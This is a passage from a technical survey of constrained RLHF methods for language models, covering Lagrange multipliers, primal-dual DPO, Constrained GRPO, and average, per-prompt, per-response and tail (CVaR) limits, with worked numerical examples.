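average shortfall ≤ ( λ_last − λ_first )/( ηK )

where the shortfall of each policy is b − E[q]. If the multiplier starts at 0 and never exceeds 5, then after 1,000 updates with η = 0.1 the average shortfall is at most 0.05. With more updates the bound approaches zero.

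The bound also holds if quality alternates between 0.5 and 0.7 around a floor of 0.6. The policy that meets the floor is then a mixture, which requires keeping every saved model and choosing one at random for each prompt. That is impractical with a thousand copies of a large network. Averaging the networks' parameters would not produce the same policy, because it does not average their answer probabilities. Choosing one saved model at random and deploying it permanently does not work either, since half the models in this example fall below the floor.

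### Primal-dual DPO

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) proves a guarantee of this averaged kind for a method that needs less memory than Safe RLHF. The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy gives r = β log( π/π_ref ) + β log Z, which DPO substitutes into the reward model's loss. The term β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels, so DPO can minimise the loss directly over the policy.

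A limit complicates this because annotators compare answers for helpfulness and for safety separately, and nobody has comparisons based on r + λq. Du and colleagues first use DPO on the helpfulness pairs to obtain a policy π_r. Since the best policy for r + λq is π_r reweighted by exp( λq/β ), λq equals β log( π/π_r ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the loss for safety pairs gives

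−log σ( (β/λ) [ log( π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x) ) − log( π(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x) ) ] )

where y_s is the safer answer and y_u the less safe one.

The original reference policy cancels out, leaving the second step of Wachi and colleagues' method, written as a DPO loss on safety pairs. The important addition is a rule for changing the multiplier λ. After each round of training, people judge whether sampled answers are safe, and the algorithm estimates the average cost from their judgements and adjusts λ before training again.

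The guarantee covers a policy drawn uniformly from all K rounds. Its loss of reward and its violation of the limit each shrink in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors due to limited preference data and imprecise cost estimates. Halving the part that depends on K therefore takes four times as many rounds, each with its own training run. The proof assumes that the algorithm can choose any distribution over answers, and the effect of network parameters is left to future work. The error from limited preference data depends on the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible answers. For a language model that product is enormous, so the result describes a trend but gives no usable error estimate.

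Du and colleagues tested two simpler versions. One held λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other started from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusted the multiplier for less than an hour, using an existing cost model instead of human judgements. Both outperformed the other methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Safe RLHF's third-round model scored better on Safe RLHF's own test prompts, but that method needed three trained models, while the fixed-λ version needed two and ran on a single graphics processor. All these scores came from Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models. The results are good evidence for the less compute-intensive loss with a well-chosen weight, but the adaptive run was too short to show much about whether a moving multiplier settles.

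### Anticipating the next step

Li and colleagues aim for *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the final model itself approaches the solution. Their method is *optimistic*, which means it uses a prediction of the next gradient. At each step it provisionally updates the policy and the multiplier, then uses the provisional values to compute the actual updates.

In their language model experiment the multiplier's gradient g_t is replaced by

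2g_t − g_(t−1)

which equals the current gradient plus its latest change. Suppose the floor is 0.6 and quality has just risen from 0.50 to 0.58. An ordinary update sees a shortfall of 0.02 and raises λ. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.06 and already lowers it, because quality is rising fast enough to overshoot. In the example with one prompt and two answers, the same linear approximation as before shows that this change alone is enough. An error that grew by 2.3% per step now shrinks by about 1.3%.

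Li and colleagues prove that, if the policy can be any distribution over answers, the distance to the optimal policy and multiplier shrinks at each step to at most ρ times its previous value, for a constant ρ < 1. For networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best policy that the network can represent. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the error in each update, multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ). This factor can reach 200 if ρ is 0.99, so slow convergence also makes the final result less precise. The proof further assumes that every allowed answer has at least some minimum probability, which must be extremely small for long answers.

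The experiment used Alpaca-7B and Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models. Its step size for log λ was 0.5, 12 to 50 times larger than in Safe RLHF, and its policy learning rate was about five times larger. Li and colleagues chose these values to make ordinary training unstable. With these values, the optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on both reward and safety. This is evidence that the optimistic version can work with badly chosen step sizes, but not that it beats a carefully tuned run of Safe RLHF. The theorem does not exactly cover the algorithm they tested, because they extrapolated only the multiplier's gradient and updated the policy with ordinary PPO steps.

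### Fixing the multiplier first, or correcting it between runs

Another way to prevent oscillation is to stop the two updates from interacting. Huang and colleagues calculate the multiplier λ in advance and keep it fixed while the network trains. But if the trained network falls short of the policy that the calculation assumed, nothing adjusts λ to compensate.

Zhang and colleagues add this feedback. Their method starts from the multiplier λ computed in advance, trains the model, measures its quality, updates λ and trains again. In their main experiment, each measurement used 64 answers to each of 600 prompts, or 38,400 answers. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the repeated method one pass over the training data per multiplier and gave the single run the same total number of passes.

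The seven targets were improvements of 3 to 9 points in average safety score over the reference policy. The repeated method came closer to all of them, while the single run tended to fall short of the low targets and overshoot the high ones. The repeated method also produced more helpful models at the same level of safety. The same reward and cost models supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the experiment shows better control of the measured safety score.

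In a second experiment, the team required minimum improvements in harmlessness and humour while maximising helpfulness. The results were close to the targets for most of the 14 combinations they tried. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when both required improvements were 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when both were 1.0, the strictest pair.

Their theory does not predict that repetition helps. It bounds the gap in average quality between the network and the optimal policy, and for both methods the bound is proportional to the square root of ν, the error with which the network can imitate any given policy. In the two-prompt example with ν = 0.01, the bound is about 0.09 for the single run and about 0.19 for the repeated method, because the second bound also allows for a different optimal multiplier when the choice is restricted to networks. These are worst cases, and both are large compared with a floor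 of 0.6. In practice, repetition probably helps by correcting for training that does not find the best network for its multiplier, which these bounds do not cover.

In principle, Zhang and colleagues' method trains the policy to its optimum for every multiplier, which takes a lot of computation. Their experiment makes only one pass over the data per multiplier, so it is closer to Safe RLHF than the theory is, though it still trains far more between updates than Safe RLHF does. They also analyse inexact training, but that guarantee applies to the best model produced during the run, and developers still have to identify that model.

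### When normalisation changes the multiplier's weight

PPO needs a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division interferes with a Lagrange multiplier.

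They write each limit as a maximum rate of violations. The cost C_k is 1 if an answer violates limit k and 0 otherwise, and the weights on the reward and all the limits sum to one. The obvious approach is to combine everything into one score, S = λ_R R − Σ λ_k C_k, and then normalise. If each component is measured in units of its own standard deviation, the weight on limit k is no longer λ_k but

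λ_k σ_k / σ_S

where σ_k is the standard deviation of C_k in the group and σ_S that of the combined score.

Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1, one answer in a group of eight violates the only limit, and the reward and the limit each have a weight of 0.5. The violation's standard deviation is then 0.33. If reward and violation are uncorrelated, the effective weights are 0.95 for the reward and 0.31 for the limit. If four of the eight answers violate the limit, the effective weights are 0.89 and 0.45, so the same multiplier has more influence in that group.

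Girgis and colleagues' Constrained GRPO normalises the reward and each cost separately before combining them using the multipliers, so that each component has its intended weight. In a small simulated world where an agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, combining before normalising drove violations to nearly zero even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first let violations rise towards the permitted 1%, which left the agent more freedom to pursue its goal.

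However, separate normalisation introduces its own distortion. Within one group, dividing the combined score by a single number preserves the relative weight of raw reward and raw violations, but dividing the components by different numbers changes it. In the example, a violation lies 2.65 standard deviations above the mean when it is the only one in eight answers, and one standard deviation above when there are four. The penalty for a violation therefore depends on how varied the sampled answers are, regardless of whether the prompt needs a stricter limit. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, but defend it on the grounds of stability.

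Their language test used GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Training rewarded short answers and imposed limits on correctness, format and whether the result was a valid integer. The team compared four methods on three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Instruct model. The baseline GDPO also normalises components separately but does not use Lagrange multipliers to enforce limits. PPO-Lagrangian uses them, together with a critic. The table gives the share of correct answers, followed in brackets by the average length in tokens.

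| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, normalise first | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

Normalising first gave more correct answers than combining first at every size, with the largest difference in the biggest model. There, combining first produced the shortest answers and the most errors, which the limit on correctness was meant to prevent. Constrained GRPO is easiest to compare with GDPO on the smallest model, where their answers were almost the same length and Constrained GRPO was 8.3 percentage points more accurate. At seven billion parameters, it was 11.9 points more accurate than GDPO but used twice as many tokens. PPO-Lagrangian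 was slightly more accurate still at that size, so the advantages of Constrained GRPO there are that its answers are shorter and it has no critic to train.

A model can still miss its limits even when the multiplier is better controlled. In a driving benchmark, Girgis and colleagues set a target of 99% for staying within the drivable area. On the benchmark's difficult real scenes, their method reached 92.8% and the version that combined first reached 88.7%, up from 78.9% for the starting model.

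### Applying the multiplier when answers are sampled

Developers can also leave the network unchanged and apply the multiplier when the model generates answers. They calibrate λ on a small set of prompts, sample several candidate answers to each new prompt, and use r + λq to choose between them. This avoids the interaction between the policy and the multiplier during training, but the calibrated λ is valid only for the selection method used in calibration.

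In the two-prompt example, a multiplier of 3.16 meets the floor of 0.6 if answers are drawn from π_λ. One way to approximate that policy is to draw candidates from the reference policy and select one with probability proportional to exp( (r + λq)/β ). With two candidates, the average quality is 0.613, and it approaches 0.600 as the number of candidates grows.

Many systems use best-of-n sampling instead, which always returns the candidate with the highest score. At the same multiplier, the showy answer scores higher than the plain one on both prompts, by 1.68 on A and 0.11 on B, so the system returns it whenever it appears among the candidates. Average quality is 0.538 with two candidates and 0.472 with four. Both are below the floor, and drawing more candidates makes the violation worse. A developer using best-of-n has to calibrate the multiplier for that rule and for the number of candidates.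 Even then, average quality can jump past the floor as the multiplier changes, as it did in the example without a KL penalty.

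## Limits on the average, on each prompt and on each response

Every method described so far controls average quality, so a policy can have a good average and still answer some prompts badly. In the two-prompt example, a floor of 0.6 on average quality leaves prompt B at 0.384, because prompt A reaches 0.816. A developer who needs acceptable quality on B has to define the limit differently.

### How the three limits are related

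Each prompt x has its own floor b(x), and E_y is the expectation over the policy's answers to x. In this notation, the three limits introduced earlier are as follows.

| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average | E[ q(x,y) ] ≥ E[ b(x) ] |
| Per-prompt | E_y[ q(x,y) ] ≥ b(x) for every prompt x |
| Per-response | q(x,y) ≥ b(x) for every prompt x and every answer y that the policy can give |

A policy that meets the per-response limit also meets the per-prompt limit, because the mean of numbers that are all at least b(x) is at least b(x). Averaging over prompts shows that the per-prompt limit implies the average one.

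The reverse implications fail. The policy with 0.816 on A and 0.384 on B meets an average floor of 0.6 but not a floor of 0.55 on B. A policy that gives the showy answer to B a quarter of the time meets the floor on B, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55, but the showy answer has a quality of only 0.1, so the policy would not meet a floor of 0.55 on each response.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, distinguish average limits from limits on every response, with the same floor for all prompts. They use average limits in their experiments because limits on every response are difficult to achieve, especially when the distribution of prompts is unknown. In one experiment they required an average length between 50 and 100 tokens, and the trained model averaged 81.3. A model that alternated between answers of 10 and 140 tokens would also have met this limit.

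### Safety compensation

Limiting only the average can be a serious problem for safety, because a model can meet the limit while still giving unsafe answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one answer to each of two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe.

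The scale of the cost makes this worse. In the cost model that Peng and colleagues fit to human safety labels, an answer with cost C is unsafe with probability σ(C). That probability is 99.3% for a cost of 5 and 0.005% for a cost of −10. Lowering the safe answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its probability of being unsafe by less than one percentage point, but offsets the other answer's entire cost. Averaging the two probabilities instead would give 49.7%, which describes the language model much better.

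Peng and colleagues also started training from a model whose average cost was already below the ceiling, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model any safer. Complementary slackness predicts this, because a limit that the policy meets with room to spare has a multiplier of zero. When they penalised each unsafe answer instead, the model produced fewer unsafe answers.

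The problem also appears in models that start out unsafe on average. After Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, the average cost on test prompts was −6.92, but 23% of the answers still had a cost above zero.

Their example has only one answer per prompt, so per-prompt and per-response limits are the same there, and it does not show which the remedy should be. Their formal definition of a "critically safe" model is a per-response limit. This is stricter, and easier to defend for safety, because a harmless answer to one user does not undo a harmful answer to another user who typed the same prompt.

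### Why a varying floor disappears inside an average

It is tempting to fix the average limit by subtracting each prompt's floor from the quality of its answers and requiring

E[ q(x,y) − b(x) ] ≥ 0.

When the limit applies only to the average, a floor that varies by prompt is equivalent to a constant one. The expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations, so the condition is the same as E[ q(x,y) ] ≥ E[ b(x) ]. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so E[ b(x) ] is a fixed number. Floors of 0.65 on A and 0.55 on B therefore impose the same limit as a floor of 0.6 on both. So do floors of 0.1 on A and 1.1 on B, even though no answer to B has a quality above 0.7.

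With a single multiplier λ, training also depends on the floors only through their average, which the multiplier update uses. The floor b(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels from the formula for the best policy, just as a constant floor did. GRPO removes it even earlier, when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

Multiplying quality by a prompt-specific weight changes the multiplier on each prompt. For example, if the limit is E[ q(x,y)/b(x) ] ≥ 1, the multiplier on prompt x becomes λ/b(x). But higher quality on one prompt can still make up for lower quality on another, at a rate that depends on their weights.

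Preventing compensation requires applying a non-linear function to the shortfall before averaging it. The simplest choice is max(0, z), which ignores surpluses. Where this function sits relative to the two expectations determines which limit it enforces. The table below shows three positions and the penalty each gives two policies when the floors are 0.65 on A and 0.55 on B. The per-prompt policy gives the showy answer on B a quarter of the time and is trained without any limit on A.

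| Penalty | Zero exactly when this limit holds | Policy from the average limit | Per-prompt policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| max( 0, E[ b(x) − q(x,y) ] ) | Average | 0 | 0 |
| E[ max( 0, b(x) − E_y[ q(x,y) ] ) ] | Per-prompt | 0.083 | 0 |
| E[ max( 0, b(x) − q(x,y) ) ] | Per-response | 0.118 | 0.056 |

A method can therefore use a rectified penalty and still allow full compensation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the first of these forms, penalising the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its threshold, and states that it enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample. It argues that enforcement per sample would mean controlling the worst violation over all possible responses, which it considers brittle. This is a fair objection to penalising the single worst response, but it applies less to the last form in the table, which averages over all violations and so does not depend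 on one extreme case.

### A multiplier for each prompt

A per-prompt limit is really one limit for each prompt, so each needs its own multiplier. The single number λ becomes a function λ(x) ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) + E[ λ(x)( E_y[ q(x,y) ] − b(x) ) ]

where the outer expectation is over prompts. For fixed multipliers, the formula for the best policy is the same as before, with λ(x) in place of λ. The dual function is

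D(λ) = E[ β log Z_λ(x) − λ(x)b(x) ].

If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the problem now splits into a separate problem for each prompt. The term for prompt x in the dual function contains only that prompt's multiplier, λ(x), so minimising a convex function of one variable gives its value. At the minimum, either λ(x) is zero or the expected quality on x equals b(x). The floor b(x) no longer cancels out, because it determines λ(x).

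In the example with floors of 0.65 and 0.55, training on reward alone already gives a quality of 0.812 on A, so λ(A) = 0. On B, a quality of 0.55 requires the showy answer to have a probability of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. The formula for the policy gives odds of exp( 2 − 0.6λ(B) ), so

λ(B) = ( 2 + log 3 )/0.6 = 5.16.

Quality on B rises from 0.384 under the average limit to 0.55. The expected proxy reward falls from 1.370 to 1.131, and J falls from 1.239 to 0.901. J has to fall because every policy that meets both floors also meets the average limit, and the policy with the highest J under the average limit does not meet both floors. The expected reward could in principle have risen.

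The average limit is the special case in which λ(x) must be the same number for every prompt. Hounie and colleagues describe it this way and point out that a fixed penalty is more restrictive still, because its multiplier is not optimised. A single multiplier is too high for some prompts and too low for others. In the example it is 3.16, but prompt A needs 0 and prompt B needs 5.16.

An average limit also protects rarer prompts less. Suppose B makes up only 10% of prompts. Training on reward alone then gives an average quality of 0.9 × 0.812 + 0.1 × 0.172 = 0.748, well above the average of the two floors, 0.64. The multiplier is therefore zero, and quality on B stays at 0.172. The per-prompt solution does not depend on how common B is, as long as B occurs at all.

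Raising the average floor can also meet the floors on individual prompts, but it can lower the expected reward. Under the exact formula, quality on each prompt never falls as λ rises, because its rate of change is Var(q)/β, with the variance taken over the answers to that prompt. A large enough single multiplier therefore meets every floor that is not too close to the best achievable quality. The smallest such multiplier is the largest of the individual multipliers. In the example, raising the average floor from 0.6 to 0.684 produces a multiplier of 5.16 and brings quality on B to 0.55. The expected reward is then 1.065 instead of 1.131, because the higher multiplier also lowers reward on A, where quality was already sufficient.

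This may not work well in practice. When Hounie and colleagues tried it in their passage-ranking task, tightening the average limit left a long tail of large violations. Increasing a fixed penalty reduced moderate violations, but the large ones persisted. The models met the limit by wide margins on easy examples and failed on hard ones. One possible reason, based on the variance formula, is that where a policy hardly ever produces a good answer, its answers vary little in quality, so a higher multiplier has little effect at first.

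### Prompts that share a network

The prompts separate only because the policy so far could treat each one independently. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so a change that improves its answers to prompt B may also change its answers to prompt A.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the network cannot distinguish A from B, so it must give the showy answer with the same probability p on both. The floor on B then requires p ≤ 0.25, and the expected reward falls to 0.5, less than half of what separate policies achieve. The multiplier on B doubles from 5.16 to 10.33 because loosening the floor on B would now allow more showy answers on A as well. Each unit of quality demanded on B therefore lowers the reward by twice as much.

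Real networks fall between this case and complete independence. Sharing can also help, for instance if checking facts on one prompt teaches the model to check them on another. Whether sharing helps or hurts, the multipliers have to be found together, because a λ(B) calculated from the answers to B alone may be wrong for the trained network.

Zero duality gap is no longer guaranteed either, for the reasons given earlier for average limits. Each prompt in the training data also has its own multiplier, often estimated from only a few sampled answers, whereas an average limit has a single multiplier estimated from all the answers.

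### Ruling out individual answers

A per-response limit forbids particular answers outright. The best policy that satisfies it is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · 1{ q(x,y) ≥ b(x) } · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. This is the policy that results from deleting the forbidden answers from the reference policy, rescaling, and then training on reward alone. Quality no longer affects the choice among the remaining answers. With a floor of 0.5, an answer with a quality of 0.51 has no disadvantage compared with one at 0.99.

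If every answer in the two-prompt example must have a quality of at least 0.5, the policy can still give either answer to A but must give the plain answer to B instead of the showy one. Quality on B rises to 0.7, and the expected reward falls to 0.881. J falls to 0.370, partly because always giving the plain answer to B moves the policy far from the reference policy, which gives it half the time. If the reference policy never gives an acceptable answer to some prompt, no policy with a finite KL penalty can meet the limit.

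No finite multiplier produces this policy exactly. Suppose the showy answer to B may have a probability of at most ε. The penalty on that answer needed to enforce this is

2 + log( (1 − ε)/ε )

which is 4.9 for ε = 5%, 8.9 for ε = 0.1%, and infinite for ε = 0. Slater's condition fails at that point, because no policy can have a violation rate below zero. Peng and colleagues cite the likely failure of this condition as a main reason for not using the ordinary Lagrangian method with strict limits.

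The reward given up remains finite even though the multiplier becomes infinite. But a language model's usual output layer assigns a positive probability to every token, so training alone cannot reduce an answer's probability to zero. A strict per-response limit also needs a filter that discards any sampled answer below the floor.

### Limits on the rate and severity of failures

Developers who cannot rule out every bad answer may still want to control how often they occur. A *chance constraint* requires

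Pr[ q(x,y) ≥ b(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is over prompts and answers. As Dhillon and colleagues note, this can be rewritten as an average limit on an indicator that is 1 when the answer meets its floor and 0 when it does not. The same Lagrangian methods therefore apply. Unlike in an ordinary average, b(x) matters here, because comparing each answer with its floor is a non-linear operation.

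A chance constraint limits how often failures occur, regardless of their size, and Hounie and colleagues object that this allows arbitrarily large violations if they are rare enough. In the two-prompt example, allowing 10% of all answers to fall below 0.5 means that prompt B can get the showy answer 20% of the time, even if that answer's quality were −100 instead of 0.1. All the failures can also fall on one rare prompt, unless the constraint applies to each prompt separately.

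A high-confidence limit on expected cost is still a limit on the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks a guarantee that the trained model satisfies such a limit with high probability. A model could have a 99% chance of meeting the limit and still give unsafe answers to a tenth of its prompts.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, accounts for severity by averaging the worst outcomes. Let Z = q(x,y) − b(x) be the amount by which an answer exceeds its floor, so negative values are failures. CVaR_α(Z) is the mean of Z over the lowest fraction α of outcomes, and the limit is CVaR_α(Z) ≥ 0. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the equivalent for costs, where the mean of the highest fraction must stay below a ceiling.

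At α = 1 this is the average limit, and as α approaches zero it becomes the per-response limit. For any α in between, it implies the average limit, because the mean of all outcomes is at least the mean of the worst ones. It also implies a chance constraint with ε = α, because if more than a fraction α of answers fell below their floors, the worst fraction α would all be failures and their mean would be negative.

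CVaR can also be written as a maximisation over a threshold t:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over t of { t − E[ max( 0, t − Z ) ]/α }

The best t is the boundary of the worst fraction α. For a fixed t, the expression contains an ordinary expectation, which training can estimate from samples. It also contains max(0, z) again, which is why a varying floor doesn't cancel out. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains language models with this form as an objective rather than as a limit. It describes risk-averse training as improving the average reward over the worst fraction of responses.

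The next table applies each kind of limit to the example. The floors differ between rows, so it does not compare equally demanding limits.

| Limit | Showy answer on B | Quality on A | Quality on B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.812 | 0.172 | 1.762 |
| Average of at least 0.6 | 0.526 | 0.816 | 0.384 | 1.370 |
| Per-prompt, 0.65 on A and 0.55 on B | 0.250 | 0.812 | 0.550 | 1.131 |
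| At most 10% of answers below 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.812 | 0.580 | 1.081 |
| Worst 10% of answers average at least 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.812 | 0.660 | 0.947 |
| Every answer at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.881 |

The CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint at the same 10% because the few remaining showy answers must be balanced by plain ones that are also among the worst 10%.

A tail limit over all answers does not guarantee every prompt its floor, since a prompt that accounts for less than a fraction α of the data can fall below its floor if other answers in the tail compensate. Conversely, the per-prompt policy meets both floors, but its worst 10% of answers all have a quality of 0.1. A developer can approximate a per-prompt limit by calculating CVaR over the prompts' expected qualities, so that the tail consists of the worst-served prompts.

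Experiments outside language modelling confirm that a good average can coexist with a bad tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 archived training runs in which simulated agents had to navigate around hazards. The runs used methods from four families of constraint. The 10% of episodes with the highest cost revealed safety violations that the average cost did not. Attempts to control this tail without losing reward had contrasting results across navigation and locomotion tasks.

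*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) generalises tail limits by weighting the quantiles of the cost distribution. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the cost that 90% of answers do not exceed. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives CVaR. The paper's method, RAD, compares the trained policy's costs with the reference policy's at every quantile. Ideally the trained policy would have lower costs at all of them, which is called *first-order stochastic dominance*.

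In the reported experiments, RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness. But its training constraint is weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvements at quantiles where the trained policy has lower costs and requires the total to reach a threshold, without subtracting the increases at quantiles where costs are higher. A large improvement in ordinary answers could therefore satisfy the constraint while the worst answers became worse. The RAD paper acknowledges that its measure does not by itself certify dominance, although weighting the upper quantiles more heavily should reduce the problem. The comparison also pools all prompts, so it cannot detect whether harm has shifted from one prompt to another.

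### When compensation is useful

For some secondary metrics, a developer wants prompts to compensate for one another. Answer length is the clearest case, because the cost of running a model depends on the total number of tokens. Suppose an easy question needs 500 tokens and a hard one needs 3,500. The model can answer both under an average limit of 2,000 tokens, but only the easy one if that limit applies to each prompt. A single multiplier is right here because it penalises every token equally, whatever the prompt.

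Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, choose an average budget for this reason, noting that olympiad problems typically need more tokens than simple arithmetic. For an answer of length L and a budget of B tokens, their method trains the policy on

r − λ max( 0, (L − B)/B )

using GRPO, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch, it updates the multiplier according to the average length L_avg:

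λ_new = λ + η( L_avg/B − 1 )

and keeps the result between zero and a maximum value.

In the policy's reward, an answer gains nothing from being shorter than the budget, but the multiplier update counts its unused tokens in full. Short answers to easy questions therefore lower λ, which reduces the penalty on long answers to hard questions.

Capping λ stops the length penalty from outweighing correctness. A wrong answer within the budget scores zero, so a correct answer of the greatest permitted length L_max should score at least zero. The maximum λ is therefore B/(L_max − B), or about 1 for a budget of 2,000 and a permitted length of 4,000.

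An ordinary Lagrangian would use (L − B)/B in the reward without clipping negative values to zero. Liu and colleagues tried this with a budget of 1,500 tokens. Early in training, the model's answers became extremely short and its reward dropped drastically. By the end it had partly recovered, and 47.4% of its test answers were correct, at an average length of 3,281 tokens. The clipped version got 48.3% correct with an average of 2,119 tokens.

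Clipping changes the original problem, however. Liu and colleagues prove that under idealised training it lowers expected reward by at most λ C, where λ is the final multiplier and C is the average fraction by which the optimal policy's answers exceed the budget, counting shorter answers as zero. The loss can therefore be largest where the best policy relies on a few very long answers, which an average budget is meant to allow. Their general bound for right-or-wrong rewards is B/L_max, which is 0.5 with the values above, or 50 percentage points of accuracy. They call the bound conservative and often loose, and the experiments support this.

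The main experiment trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The table shows its results on four sets of mathematics questions.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.8% | 34.8% | 8,140 | 3,976 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.9% | 49.0% | 5,410 | 2,448 |
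| Minerva | 27.6% | 31.8% | 4,134 | 1,869 |
| MATH | 85.9% | 85.6% | 3,019 | 1,556 |
| Mean of the four | 51.1% | 50.3% | 5,176 | 2,462 |

The trained model used 52% fewer tokens and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on average. It still used about 2.5 times as many tokens on AIME, a competition for strong school students, as on MATH. ThinkPrune, the best competing method for limiting length, reached 49.7% accuracy with 2,819 tokens. Training with GRPO on correctness alone gave 48.4% with 3,484 tokens, so the length budget probably did not cause all of the lost accuracy.

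In the mean accuracy, a gain of 4 points on Minerva offset much of the loss of 4 points on AIME and 3 on OlympiadBench. Halving the budget to 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by a further 6.7 points on AIME but only 1.9 on MATH. The hard questions received more tokens than the easy ones at every budget, but they lost more accuracy when the budget shrank.

On a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a budget of 1,500 tokens reduced average length by 71% and accuracy by 2.1 points. The trained DeepScaleR model was also tested on general knowledge and logical reasoning, which were not part of the training. On these tests, it used 44% fewer tokens than the version trained with GRPO alone and scored 0.6 points lower.

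Answers in the main test averaged 2,462 tokens, above the budget of 2,000. The budget applied to the mixture of questions used in training, where answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens, while the tests used a different mixture and allowed 32,000. A policy that meets an average limit on one mixture of prompts can exceed it on another, even when its behaviour on each prompt stays the same. Liu and colleagues also list as a limitation that one global budget may not capture what particular prompts need.

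## Where a prompt's limit comes from

A per-prompt limit needs a floor b(x) for every prompt. The two-prompt example assumed floors of 0.65 and 0.55, but a developer with thousands of prompts needs a rule for setting them. The choice of rule also depends on whether a quality score of 0.55 means the same thing on every prompt, which it generally doesn't if the score comes from a model trained on comparisons.

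### Why one cut-off can mean different things

A quality model trained on comparisons usually has the same loss as the reward model, based on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, so only differences between scores matter. If we add an amount f(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, the difference between two answers y₁ and y₂ becomes

[ q(x,y₁) + f(x) ] − [ q(x,y₂) + f(x) ] = q(x,y₁) − q(x,y₂)

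so every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the training loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states and proves this result. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help as long as both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt.

Each prompt therefore has one arbitrary number. A per-prompt limit depends on all of these numbers, whereas an average limit depends only on their mean, which a single correction to the floor can remove.

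In the example, the plain answer to prompt B scores 0.7 and the showy one 0.1, so a floor of 0.55 on the average score limits the showy answer to 25% of responses. If we add 0.45 to both scores, even the showy answer meets the floor, so the multiplier falls to zero and the showy answer returns to 88%. If we instead subtract 0.2 from both original scores, the plain answer scores 0.5 and no policy can meet the floor. All three sets of scores fit the annotators' comparisons equally well.

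A trained network probably gives similar offsets to similar prompts, so the shifts may be less erratic than this. But the comparisons do not show how large the shifts are.

### A floor relative to the reference policy

One remedy is to measure each prompt's floor from the reference policy's own answers to that prompt:

b(x) = E_ref[ q(x,y) ] + m

where E_ref is the expectation over those answers and m is a margin. Adding f(x) to the scores raises the trained policy's expected quality and the floor by the same amount, so the limit does not change. A quantile of the reference policy's scores also moves by exactly f(x), and works just as well. The improvement that Huang and colleagues require has this form, but averaged over prompts. The shift cancels only if the same quality model scores both policies. A developer who retrains that model has to score the reference answers again.

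With m = 0, the reference policy meets every floor, so all the floors can always be met together. A positive margin removes this guarantee. On prompt A, the reference policy averages 0.85 and the best answer scores 0.9, so an improvement of 0.1 is impossible. On prompt B, the average is 0.4 and the best answer scores 0.7, so the same improvement is easy. A uniform margin is therefore hardest to meet on prompts where the reference policy's average is already close to the best score.

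A margin of zero can also leave no room to increase the reward. In the example, it limits the showy answer to 50% on both prompts, and the best policy within that limit is the reference policy itself. Allowing quality to fall by 0.1 sets the floors at 0.75 for prompt A and 0.30 for prompt B. The floor then doesn't restrict the policy on A, the showy answer rises to 67% on B, and the expected reward is 1.548. But quality on B falls to 0.30. The floor allows this because the reference policy was poor on B, regardless of what users may need.

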